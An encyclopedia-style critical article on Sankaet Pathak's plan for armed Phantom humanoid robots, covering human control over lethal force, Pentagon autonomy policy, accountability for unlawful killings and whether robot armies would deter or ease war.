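# Criticism of Sankaet Pathak's plan for humanoid robot soldiers

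## Pathak's case for sending humanoid robots to war

Sankaet Pathak is the chief executive and co-founder of Foundation Future Industries (Foundation), a San Francisco company that builds the Phantom humanoid robot. Humanoids have roughly human bodies, with two legs, two arms and hands, so they can work in places and use tools made for people. Most companies in the field build them for factories, warehouses or homes. Pathak sells to factories, but he also wants armed Phantoms to fight in place of soldiers. Arms-control advocates, ethicists, roboticists, politicians and journalists have objected. They ask who would control the killing, who would be held responsible for unlawful killings, whether robot armies would make wars easier to start, and whether the robots work.

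### The founders and the robot

Pathak trained as an electrical engineer and then ran Synapse, a banking services company that filed for bankruptcy in 2024. In April 2026, Semafor reported that Synapse's creditors and users were still fighting for millions of dollars. Pathak started Foundation in 2024 with Arjun Sethi and Mike LeBlanc, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026).

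LeBlanc spent 14 years in the US Marine Corps, according to Campbell's TIME report, *March of the Machines* (2026). *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a Ugandan reprint in The Independent with some additions, puts his combat missions at more than 300. He argued much of the military case in public, but Foundation Future Industries announced in December 2026 that it had dismissed him for cause on November 25. LeBlanc has sued the company and Pathak, alleging wrongful termination, defamation and unpaid wages, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026).

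The first Phantom, the MK-1, stands 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs about 176 pounds and walks at nearly 4 miles an hour. Its joints have low-friction gearboxes, so a person can push back a moving arm, which makes the robot somewhat safer to stand next to. Foundation launched the larger MK-2 in November 2026 and says it weighs about 195 pounds and can carry 200. The robot's control software is called Cortex, and the company says the upcoming version, Cortex II, will take instructions in plain language and learn new skills by demonstration.

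### How much a person decides

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Two other arrangements keep a person involved. With a human in the loop, the machine may propose a target, but a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so it shoots if the person does nothing.

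In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance over a data link. The operator can control everything the robot does, down to where it puts its feet, or take over only when its software fails.

Campaigners want the law to require meaningful human control, under which a person must understand and decide on the use of force, not merely be present or press a button. An operator who approves a shot in half a second from a blurred picture is in the loop but would not meet that standard. The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross have jointly called for a treaty by the end of 2026 that would prohibit systems without such control.

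In *Terminator?*, Koetsier's podcast interview from late November 2025, Pathak said the Phantom robots would be "autonomous on how, but not on what" (the transcript is machine-made, so the wording may be slightly off). People would decide where the robot goes and where it shoots, and software would handle its movement.

### From maintenance to weapons

In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, Pathak told Asplund that he at first wanted to do only defense work. He said this was because he hopes to build cities on other planets one day and thought the military was the best place to teach robots how. The interview is undated, but Pathak mentioned first deliveries that April and May, which suggests early 2025. He said that when Foundation began talking to the Department of Defense, the first applications officials wanted were all in maintenance or logistics. Factories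 needed the same things, so the company decided to serve both.

In October 2025, Pathak called the robots a "first line of defense" in NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*, saying they would cut casualties in ground warfare. They would begin as ground drones for reconnaissance and defensive operations, and later versions might carry weapons in attacks. He predicted that within ten years armies would send humanoids into active battlefields first, with soldiers following only if necessary. NewsNation noted that Foundation was breaking with major robotics companies that had pledged not to weaponize their machines.

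A month later, *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, Koetsier's summary of his Forbes column, used the phrase "first body in" for a Phantom that would scout buildings, carry weapons and take risks in a soldier's place. In the podcast, Koetsier remarked that most of the military jobs Pathak had listed involved moving, checking and building things, not pulling a trigger. Pathak replied that the robot probably would pull the trigger at some point, and that Foundation was already setting up its first pilot for breaching buildings.

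Talk of weapons became more concrete in 2026. In February, *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Foundation was discussing a wider military role, potentially including arms, with officials tied to President Trump. By April, according to Semafor, the company was planning front-line deployments in places where civilians are out of reach. In June, the BBC listed supply pickup, reconnaissance, casualty recovery, hazard inspection and potential "frontline weaponization" among Phantom's intended jobs, according to Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* Pathak told Euronews Next he expected to start testing weapon options "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*.

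A former employee told Focal News that Foundation's turn toward defense during 2025 surprised staff and led at least two to quit. This is hard to reconcile with Pathak's account that the company began with defense, unless he had the military aim from the start but hired people mainly to build factory robots. The company's emphasis may now be shifting again. In the December 2026 announcement, Pathak said Foundation's mission was to build "the best heavy industrial robots in the world", and the company named mines, ports and construction sites as places for the MK-2. But he still appears interested in military work, since the same announcement introduced two new advisers on defense strategy.

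### The arguments

Pathak argues that robots could save soldiers' lives by going through doors first. The first soldier through a door does not know what is on the other side, and often dies or is wounded. If a robot goes first, the worst outcome at that moment is a broken machine. LeBlanc told Campbell that there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war". He also cited Ukraine, where troops in dug-in positions face drone attack every time they step outside. A humanoid could bring them supplies, or look inside low bunkers that drones cannot enter. It could also work amid radiation, chemical agents or germs that would kill a person.

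An unarmed robot would also spare the first soldier, so these arguments support sending a robot but not yet arming one. Pathak argues that if the first body in is "docile", the defenders will stay hidden and the soldiers who follow will meet them anyway, so the robot has to be "first body in and deadly". This prediction about how defenders behave is plausible, but he cites no trial of it. The case for an armed Phantom depends on it more than the case for a scout does.

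Pathak's second argument is that humanoids would reduce the loss of innocent life. He says that if an army wants one person in a building and does not want to risk its own troops, its only option today is to bring down the whole building with everyone in it. A humanoid could go in and look for that person instead.

Where a bomb really is the alternative, this is a strong argument, perhaps his strongest. But the choice is no longer as stark as he makes it. The Independent describes drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to fly through windows and kill chosen individuals. A humanoid could also open doors, search room by room and perhaps take prisoners, though taking prisoners may not require a human shape. In late January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot that resembled a small tank. And if Phantom replaced a raid by trained soldiers, who can also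 pick out one person among many, it would save soldiers' lives but offer no obvious gain in precision.

Pathak developed his case for giving robots legs and hands in car factories, where carrying a bumper takes two hands and a wheeled robot turns too slowly in cramped spaces. Conventional automation also requires a plant to rebuild its line, which takes 12 to 18 months, while a humanoid can take over a job a worker has left. He applies the same reasoning to war, arguing that because the world is built for human bodies, a humanoid can use existing tools and weapons. LeBlanc pointed to the American stock of .50-caliber guns, grenade launchers and Humvees, all made for human hands, and said a humanoid "really unlocks the entire U.S. military". He also thought a human-like heat signature might confuse enemy surveillance.

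Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who runs a laundry-robot company, watched a video of Phantom loading mortar shells and was unpersuaded. "You just make an auto turret," he told Focal News. He is probably right about any single repeated job, because a purpose-built machine will usually be simpler. LeBlanc's argument holds only to the extent that Phantom can actually do many jobs, moving from a truck to a door to a machine gun.

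LeBlanc's claim about restraint goes further than anything in Pathak's interviews. Soldiers under stress sometimes commit war crimes, and LeBlanc expected a robot, which feels neither fear nor fatigue, to act with more restraint and precision than a frightened nineteen-year-old. It seems right that a machine with no life to lose can wait before firing. But if a person must approve every shot, restraint depends on that person, and the benefit comes from the operator being somewhere safe with time to think. If the robot fires on its own, it must also read the scene correctly. The Independent gives the example of a child running up with open scissors, which any soldier would recognize as almost no threat. Robots would therefore remove one cause of bad shootings, but bad software might add another.

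Competition with China and Russia underlies all of these arguments. Pathak says that both countries are pursuing the same machines and that the United States already spends about $100,000 for every $1,000 its opponents spend. He wants the United States to have cheaper and smarter tools, and he thinks a large enough robot force would deter attack.

### A building search, step by step

Pathak has described the parts of such a mission in different interviews. Together, they suggest roughly the following sequence if the order were, for example, to find one armed man in a two-storey house.

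A person sets the goal, and a reasoning model, a language model that can also interpret camera images, turns it into a list of steps: walk to the door, open it, look through the front room, climb the stairs. Pathak told Asplund that this part was close to a commodity, and that a developer could get it by fine-tuning Meta's open Llama model. In his example, a person asks for something healthy to eat, and the model identifies an apple and lists the steps for fetching it, with coordinates for the apple and the table.

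The recipe lists what to do, and a separate action model generates the movements for each step, such as shifting the right hand from one position to another and closing the grip. Foundation was building this model itself because Pathak thought nothing on the market was any good. When the action model makes a mistake, a human takes over by teleoperation, and engineers label the episode and train the model on it. Pathak does not want people steering the robots full-time, because around-the-clock work would take three operators per robot, or 30,000 for a fleet of 10,000.

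Pathak told NewsNation that AI may flag targets, chart paths and calculate trajectories, but a human makes the final decision on using the weapon. For example, if a robot's cameras pick up a man holding a rifle on an upper floor, the software can flag him as a possible target. The operator then looks at the picture and approves or refuses the shot.

The plan has two weaknesses. First, Pathak reserves "where to go" for people, yet he also has the software charting paths. In a house nobody has mapped, choosing the next door also means choosing whom the robot will meet, so the software would make some of the decisions he reserves for people. Second, an armed opponent will not wait while the robot asks a person for permission to fire, and the request needs a working data link. Russian jamming has already led Ukraine to use drones that fire without a person's approval when the link fails. A robot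 that must wait for permission may lose the fight, which gives an army a reason to have people supervise the robot instead of approving each shot.

### What Phantom has done so far

Most of Phantom's documented work is industrial. In November 2025 Pathak said that two robots were working three shifts a day at a car plant, in a small cell where they could stay plugged in. Foundation also has US military research contracts, though Focal News disputes the company's claimed total of $24 million. As of March 2026 Foundation was due to begin tests with a Marine Corps course on methods of entry, in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors so that troops could breach sites more safely. Pathak has also pitched the robot for surveillance on the southern border. He said that Foundation had demonstrated it to Homeland Security officials, but the department replied that it had no pilot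 programs or active prime contracts with the company, according to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026).

The best-known trial, in Ukraine, may not have happened. Foundation said it sent two MK-1s there in February 2026 for supply runs and reconnaissance, and many outlets repeated this. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reported that the robots had undergone tests for supply pickups in combat zones. In November 2026, Focal News published a different account. Craig Smith, a journalist who traveled with the team, said the robots never crossed the border, and Brave1, a Ukrainian defense-technology organization, confirmed that no demonstrations took place. LeBlanc later said in an email that he had not meant to imply that the company had given a demonstration.

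A companion on the trip and the Ukrainian organization give matching accounts, and LeBlanc concedes much of what they say in his email, so their version is more credible than the company's original announcement. LeBlanc may still have learned a lot from what he saw of the war, which he called "a complete robot war". But Pathak has presented weapons testing as the next step after the Ukrainian pilots, and without them he has no battlefield trial to base it on.

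## Who decides to kill, and who answers for it

Nobody has reported a Phantom firing in combat, so the dispute over who would control one is about what Pathak says he intends and what the US military would allow. He explained his position most fully to the BBC in June 2026, in an article that Hiru News republished. He said humans should be "in the loop", approving any use of lethal force before the robot can act. But he made an exception for cases where firing autonomously might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe, and said human approval matters less in some scenarios. He had mentioned no exceptions to Koetsier seven months earlier.

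### What the exceptions leave of the rule

In the earlier example of the two-storey house search, the operator's picture could freeze just as the robot's cameras pick up a man reaching for what could be a detonator. If it is one, waiting might kill everyone in the building, and a soldier standing there would probably shoot. The case for letting the robot fire is strong, but with the operator cut off, only the software can judge whether the object is a detonator or a phone. The software would then determine whether Pathak's rule applies as well as whether to shoot.

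A commander could instead decide beforehand by switching on autonomous firing for that house and hour. A person would then have authorized the use of force, but without seeing the man or anything else in the room.

Either way, Foundation would have to build a Phantom that can select and shoot a person without human help. An army could then remove the need for human approval by changing a setting. This probably matters more than how rarely Pathak expects the exception to apply.

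The BBC article gives no examples of the scenarios in which approval matters less, so they are harder to assess. Pathak concedes little if he means shooting down a drone or disabling another robot, since nobody dies, but a lot if he means front-line areas without civilians, where Foundation has planned deployments. Even there, someone has to recognize enemy soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, because the law of war protects them too.

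### Jamming and the pressure to automate

Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, told TIME that the appeal of removing human control is so strong that "it's a slippery slope." She added that neither side in a war can see what the other is doing, which raises further concerns.

In Ukraine, jamming creates the pressure toward autonomy that a slippery-slope argument depends on. A remotely operated drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands back, usually by radio, and a jammer drowns those signals in noise. Without the link, most unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An army that keeps losing drones this way has good reason to put target recognition on board so that they can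 attack without a pilot, as some Ukrainian quadcopters already do. The enemy then has a reason to do the same, and neither army can check how much the other still leaves to people.

Staffing adds to the pressure to automate. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by a small drone, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Supporters and critics of military AI both describe this pressure. In War on the Rocks, a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the department's autonomy policy argued that the war had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary because jamming disrupts remotely piloted ones.

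It is less clear how far Ukraine has gone toward full autonomy. A person still chooses the target when a pilot picks out a tank and the drone flies the last stretch alone after losing its link, but not when the drone loses its link and then searches for something to hit. CSIS says that no one has fielded full autonomy from start to finish, but later in the same analysis describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that jamming pushes people out of the last stage of an attack, but weaker evidence that it pushes them out of choosing whom to attack.

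Those two stages would be hard to keep apart for a humanoid inside a building. A drone pilot can often pick a target before the final approach, but Phantom would meet people one room at a time, behind walls that weaken radio signals even without jamming. The robot could trail a fiber-optic cable, as some drones flown by both armies in Ukraine do. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, but it could snag on a door. A soldier could also operate the robot from across the street. If fixes like these work, an army would have less reason to let the robot fire on its own.

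According to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*, Foundation's ambition to "reduce teleoperation needs over time" is in tension with its promise to keep a human in the loop, because software that needs less help with each version is moving toward full autonomy. This objection confuses steering a robot with authorizing it to fire. Foundation could stop steering its robots altogether and still require a person to approve every shot.

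The objection is stronger when it concerns attention. An operator who steers one robot has watched it walk through the house, but one who only answers requests for approval, perhaps from ten robots at once, may first see each target when the request arrives. The second operator's approval would satisfy Pathak's rule but might fall well short of meaningful human control.

### What the Pentagon requires

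Press accounts often suggest that American policy already settles who decides to kill. The Independent reports that Pentagon protocols allow automated systems to engage targets only with human approval, and The Next Web reports that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires a human in the loop.

That directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), supports neither account. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", use the phrase "human in the loop", or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the misreading that the policy requires a human in the loop before the 2023 revision. The policy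 also sets out which weapons need an extra review. A Lawfare analysis describes a related mistake, common inside and outside the Pentagon, of thinking that the policy bans certain weapons.

Pathak's exceptions would determine whether Phantom needed that review. If an operator had to select every target, Phantom would count as a semi-autonomous weapon and could skip the review. The directive is still looser than Pathak's rule, because it lets the operator select a specific group, such as four men on an upper floor, and leave the timing of each shot to the software. An order to shoot anyone carrying a rifle would not qualify, because it covers a general class of targets rather than specific ones.

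If Phantom also had a mode for firing on its own, the Department of Defense would treat it as an autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group of three before fielding. Among other things, they would check that the robot stops an attack or prompts its operator when it cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended. Some weapons that defend bases and vehicles are exempt from this review, but only for attacks on objects such as incoming missiles, not on people. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

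So the review is a serious hurdle, but officials could still approve a Phantom that shoots people without a human's go-ahead. The directive is also less explicit about jamming than it was in 2012, when it barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits this rule, though its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect.

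Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone use. The directive also does not bind the Department of Homeland Security, to which Foundation has pitched Phantom for border surveillance. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit the waivers.

On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline fell in early September, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* urged officials to build human control into the weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority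 over lethal force.

Foundation's own promise could be stricter than the directive, but it would hold only as long as the customer kept it. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a separate policy would make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's condition that its models not be used in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be too pessimistic, but it is hard to see how Pathak could enforce his rule on a robot the army already owns.

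### Dignity

Peter Asaro, a roboticist and philosopher who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has an objection that would apply even if the robots never shot the wrong person. "It's a question of human dignity," he said in the TIME article. Machines are not moral or legal agents, and in his view they will never understand the ethical implications of what they do, so if software alone selects and kills someone, nobody has considered whether that person should die.

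An artillery shell understands nothing either, and few people object to artillery for that reason. Asaro could answer that a person chose where the shell would land. But then his objection is much weaker against a Phantom whose operator really looks and decides, and it applies mainly to Pathak's exceptions.

Some critics argue that distance from the target leads operators to see people as data points and accept killing more easily. Requiring a remote operator's approval does not address this. But an operator who is in no danger also has less reason to panic, and without trials it is hard to guess which effect would be larger.

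Bonnie Docherty, a lecturer at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says that the legal, ethical and accountability concerns "outweigh any potential benefits". Because she weighs these concerns against benefits, evidence could in principle change that judgment, such as a record of armed robots sparing civilians whom soldiers or bombs would have killed. Nobody has such a record for humanoids, and having one would not undermine Asaro's argument.

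### A child with scissors

Accountability is the most concrete of Docherty's concerns. Suppose a Phantom is guarding a checkpoint in an occupied town when a child runs towards it holding open scissors. She may not be afraid of the robot. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that people may come to trust human-like machines as civilian use grows, and so misread the danger. The software classifies the scissors as a blade and her running as an attack, and the robot kills her.

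Two older works explain why critics fear that nobody would answer for her death. In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and that nobody can when a fully autonomous weapon does the killing. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic made a legal version of this argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015), with Docherty as lead author.

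If the operator approved the shot, the case would resemble one against a soldier who misjudged a threat. Investigators would ask what the operator saw and how long they had to look. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so an honest mistake would probably not be one, though military law can punish negligence. If the link was down and the robot fired on its own, the operator made no decision for a court to judge. An operator supervising the robot with one second to press stop might take the blame for something almost nobody could have prevented.

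Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Because a robot has no intent, it cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine does not make the commander who sent it liable for what it does. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for instance by posting the robot near a school despite reports that it misidentified children. Sparrow went further, arguing that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to blame commanders for choices that their orders did not determine.

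The programmers worked months earlier and presumably wanted the robot not to shoot children. Dozens of people may have contributed to the model, and because its behavior comes from training examples, there may be no faulty line of code to trace to any of them. Sparrow compared holding programmers responsible for an autonomous machine to holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. He also noted that if the programmers disclosed the risk of mistakes, the people who used the weapon anyway took on that risk.

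The manufacturer, Foundation, could not face trial at the International Criminal Court, which tries only individuals. The child's family could try to sue in an American court. But under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, military contractors can avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The family would also have to prove from another country, probably without much money, that complex software was defective.

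Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that existing law covers the case. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in a 2013 reply that people remain responsible even when no one controls a particular attack, because people still program the weapon and decide to use it. The Department of Defense's directive similarly requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war. On this view, a commander who sends an unreliable robot among children is like one who fires inaccurate artillery into a town. The state may also owe compensation for unlawful acts by its forces, no matter who launched the attack.

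This reply seems right about reckless commanders, and it weakens the claim that no one could ever be liable. It is less convincing when the robot had tested well and the commander took reasonable care, but the robot still killed the child. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes that no court punishes, so part of this gap in accountability existed before robots. But a soldier can at least explain the decision to an investigator. With a robot, investigators would have recordings and software logs, which might be better evidence of what happened without showing that any person did wrong.

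For Phantom, the size of the responsibility gap depends largely on Pathak's exceptions. An operator who approves a shot with enough time and a clear picture can be questioned and perhaps charged, but if the robot fires alone, any case has to be based on earlier decisions by people who never saw the child.

### Pathak's replies

Pathak has mostly responded to a different fear, that humanoids could be used for mass destruction. He told WIRED in July 2026 that doomsday scenarios are "very, very overblown for humanoids". According to Politis, he told Euronews Next that same month that sending humanoids to cause mass destruction makes little sense because a bomb would be cheaper, and that an AI trying to destroy humanity would be far more likely to use drones or nuclear weapons. He worries more about people misusing widely available AI models for cyberattacks, disinformation or arming consumer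 drones.

These are reasonable answers to someone who fears a robot uprising, but the arguments of Kavanagh, Asaro and Docherty do not depend on one. The child at the checkpoint dies even though every robot is still under its army's command. The price of a bomb is also irrelevant to that case, because nobody was trying to cause mass destruction.

Pathak's more relevant claim, made to WIRED, is that he cannot end wars but can help make them more precise, "reducing collateral damage as much as possible". If he is right, Docherty would have to weigh that as a benefit. It would not answer Asaro, who objects to how a machine makes the choice, however rarely it errs. It would not answer Kavanagh either, because a more precise robot would give an army another reason to let it fire on its own.

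Pathak also told Euronews Next that he saw no reason to treat humanoids differently from other precision weapons, such as armed drones. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to the human shape, although van Rooijen's point about misplaced trust applies especially to humanoids. It does not answer the objections about control and accountability, which critics also raise about drones.

Greater precision would make deaths like the child's rarer, but someone would still have to answer for those that happened. In the published interviews with Koetsier, the BBC and WIRED, Pathak does not say who that should be, who would have authority to switch on autonomous firing, or whether Foundation would accept any liability if its software mistook a child for an attacker.

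## Whether robot armies would prevent war or make it easier to start

In the BBC interview that Hiru News republished, Pathak imagined a ground force of hundreds of thousands of humanoids and said it could be a major deterrent to conflict. According to The Independent, LeBlanc believed while he was still at Foundation that giant humanoid armies would eventually cancel out each side's tactical advantage, much as nuclear weapons do, and make escalation far less likely. Critics expect robot armies to make war more likely, because a government that risks only machines has less to lose by fighting.

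### The nuclear comparison

A country can deter an attack by convincing the attacker that the attack would fail, or by threatening severe retaliation even if it succeeds. Nuclear weapons deter mainly through retaliation, because a country that has lost on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities.

Robots could deter an invasion by making it look hopeless. Suppose a country with few young people stationed 200,000 working Phantoms in towns along its border with a country that has a much bigger army. An invader would have to clear the towns building by building, and the defender could replace lost robots from a factory. LeBlanc's comparison holds reasonably well in this case, because neither side would expect to gain by attacking. But robots that can defend a town can probably also capture one, so the same army would alarm neighboring countries.

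The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because leaders who misjudge a nuclear rival can lose whole cities in an hour, while those who misjudge a robot army lose machines that Pathak hopes will eventually cost less than $20,000 each. They can buy more robots and try again, or give up without having to explain thousands of deaths at home.

LeBlanc's other main argument makes this problem worse. He looked forward to "droid battles", with humanoids walking towards each other under a sky full of drones, and said war would then become an economic conflict, which was "all for the better". It would certainly be better than the same battle fought by people. But nuclear weapons deter because the war would be unbearable, so the more bearable robots make war, as LeBlanc hoped they would, the less they would deter it.

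Collin Otis, a co-founder of the military software company Scout AI, makes a version of this argument that avoids some of these problems. He expects unmanned forces to fight until one side clearly wins, and the loser to surrender because no nation would want to subject its people to the winner's machines. In that case the threat to civilians would end the war, so robots would not have taken people out of it. A government might also refuse to surrender. LeBlanc expected that once soldiers left the battlefield, the only attacks left would be those meant to break a population's will, such as Russia's strikes on the Ukrainian power grid. He thought such strikes were preferable to firebombing people, though they can be war crimes.

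It is also hard to show an enemy how strong a robot army is. A nuclear test proves that a bomb works, but a parade of Phantoms would not show how well they fight, because that depends on secret software and on whether the enemy has secretly found a way to jam it. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that two countries can end up in a war that both would rather avoid when each knows things about its own strength that it cannot credibly reveal. Robot armies seem likely to add to that uncertainty.

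Nuclear weapons are also very hard to get. Anna Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against autonomous weapons, pointed out in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. This applies much more to small drones than to humanoids, at least for now. But if Phantoms become as cheap as Pathak hopes, such groups could acquire them too, and threats of retaliation would do little to deter groups that have no territory.

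### A good cold war

Pathak told TIME that world war is bad but that a cold war is "genuinely a good thing", because it forces everybody to innovate very fast. He wants China, America and everybody else to have humanoid robots.

Pathak has a point about innovation, since rivalry with the Soviet Union led the United States to fund early satellites and the computer network that became the internet. Nuclear weapons also helped keep the superpowers from attacking each other directly, though they came close during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But both armed and fought in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan that killed millions of people. A government would probably find robot soldiers most useful in smaller wars like these, since it could join in without sending its own people.

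Wanting everybody to have humanoids fits LeBlanc's idea of a balance, but it fits less well with Foundation's pitch that the United States must not fall behind. A balance requires rivals to catch up, and until they do, whoever is ahead has a temporary advantage and a reason to use it. LeBlanc said that humanoid soldiers would be part of America's next conflict, and that the country could not spend decades developing them because its adversaries would not take that long. This argument for getting there first gives the other side the same reason to hurry.

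### When only machines are at risk

"The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," Kavanagh told TIME. A government that can fight without losing its own soldiers has one less reason to avoid war.

American history offers some support for the view that low risk to soldiers weakens political and legal checks on war. After 18 soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States pulled out of Somalia, and the memory contributed to its refusal to intervene in the Rwandan genocide a year later. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could keep bombing Libya past a 60-day legal limit without asking Congress. Part of its reasoning was that American forces faced little risk of casualties.

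But Kavanagh claims only that the prospect of deaths sometimes restrains governments. It did not keep the United States out of Iraq in 2003, and some 350,000 deaths had not led Russia to stop its war in Ukraine by early 2026. The restraint is probably strongest in democracies, where voters can punish a leader for casualties. Making intervention easier is also not always bad. Robots that could have protected people in Rwanda without risking foreign soldiers might have saved a great many lives. Kavanagh's argument shows that robots would make both good and bad interventions easier, and the worry is that governments are poor at telling them apart.

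TIME illustrated the danger with a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a crewed American warship through it would be a bold step, because sinking the ship could kill hundreds of sailors. An unmanned submersible would seem less confrontational, so the United States might be more willing to send one, and China might be more willing to sink it because nobody would die. Each step would seem safer than its crewed equivalent, but the two countries would now be shooting at each other's vessels, and the fighting could escalate to involve people.

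The loss of a machine may be less likely to lead to war than the loss of a person. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and within days the two countries were close to war. Iran may well have been readier to shoot because the drone had no pilot, but that also made it easier for Trump to call off the strike.

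Humanoids would benefit less from this effect than submersibles or high-flying drones. A submersible can sink without hurting anyone, but Foundation wants Phantoms to go into buildings, where a clash between machines can easily kill the people who live there. The country that sent the robots might see the fight as bloodless even if residents died.

### Spread, capture and the border

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including China's Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They argued that arming such robots creates new risks of harm because anyone can buy them and they can reach places where people live and work. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

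Pathak told the BBC it was dangerous that more firms were not following Foundation's lead. If China arms its humanoids and American companies refuse, the United States could lack a weapon its rival has, which is a real drawback of the pledge. But the signatories were worried about robots sold widely to the public, and Pathak plans to sell much the same machine to factories and armies. If more companies sold armed robots, prices would also fall and the robots would spread faster, and he does not explain how they would be kept from America's rivals.

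The pledge is also weaker than it sounds because it binds only the robot's maker, not its buyers. In 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that resembled a Unitree model.

Enemies could also capture the robots. The Independent compares captured drones to flying smartphones because they hold detailed intelligence. A captured Phantom might contain video of its own side's positions, and enemy engineers could study how it recognizes targets to help their troops disguise themselves. Encryption and automatic erasure would help protect the data, but they would not stop anyone from copying the hardware.

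Hacking could be worse, because an enemy might use a software back door to hijack a whole fleet and turn it on its owners, or commit atrocities that nobody could trace. No such attack on humanoids is on record, so this remains a guess. Still, robots that run the same software share the same flaws, and an enemy who found a flaw would have a reason to strike before the owner fixed it, which would undermine the fleet as a deterrent. There is no easy fix, because a hacker could also get in through the link a person uses to approve each shot, and cutting that link would leave the robot to decide alone.

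The robots might also be used inside the United States. Pathak told Fox News that Foundation was talking to "almost all national security government bodies" and starting to negotiate contracts, according to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*. He pictured Phantoms patrolling rugged terrain on the southern border and flagging possible crossings for federal agents. But Wilkins (2026) reports in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* that the department had no contract with Foundation in August 2026 and that any deal was still some way off.

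A robot that only watches and reports is much less alarming than one that shoots. TIME was concerned about what might follow, at a time when heavily armed immigration officers were already operating in American cities and facial recognition was known to make biased errors. Border patrols also matter for the treaty debate because the UN talks deal with weapons in armed conflict, so even a strong agreement would probably not cover a police robot.

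### What Stop Killer Robots has said and done

Nicole van Rooijen, speaking for the campaign in the same BBC article, said lethal autonomous weapons of any form lower the barrier to warfare, dehumanize conflict and blur accountability. She found the human form "extra worrying" because people may come to trust it. She called for international rules to de-escalate the arms race.

The worry about trust is plausible but untested. People who have encountered friendly robots in a warehouse might still run from one carrying a rifle.

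Stop Killer Robots does not appear to have done anything about Foundation beyond commenting to the press. In autumn 2026, the newest items on its *Latest news* page were about UN votes and meetings, apart from a job advertisement. Its recent publications were mostly statements to UN meetings and regional briefings. This makes sense for a coalition of more than 270 organizations that wants a law covering every manufacturer, but it means Foundation has faced little direct pressure from the best-known group in the field.

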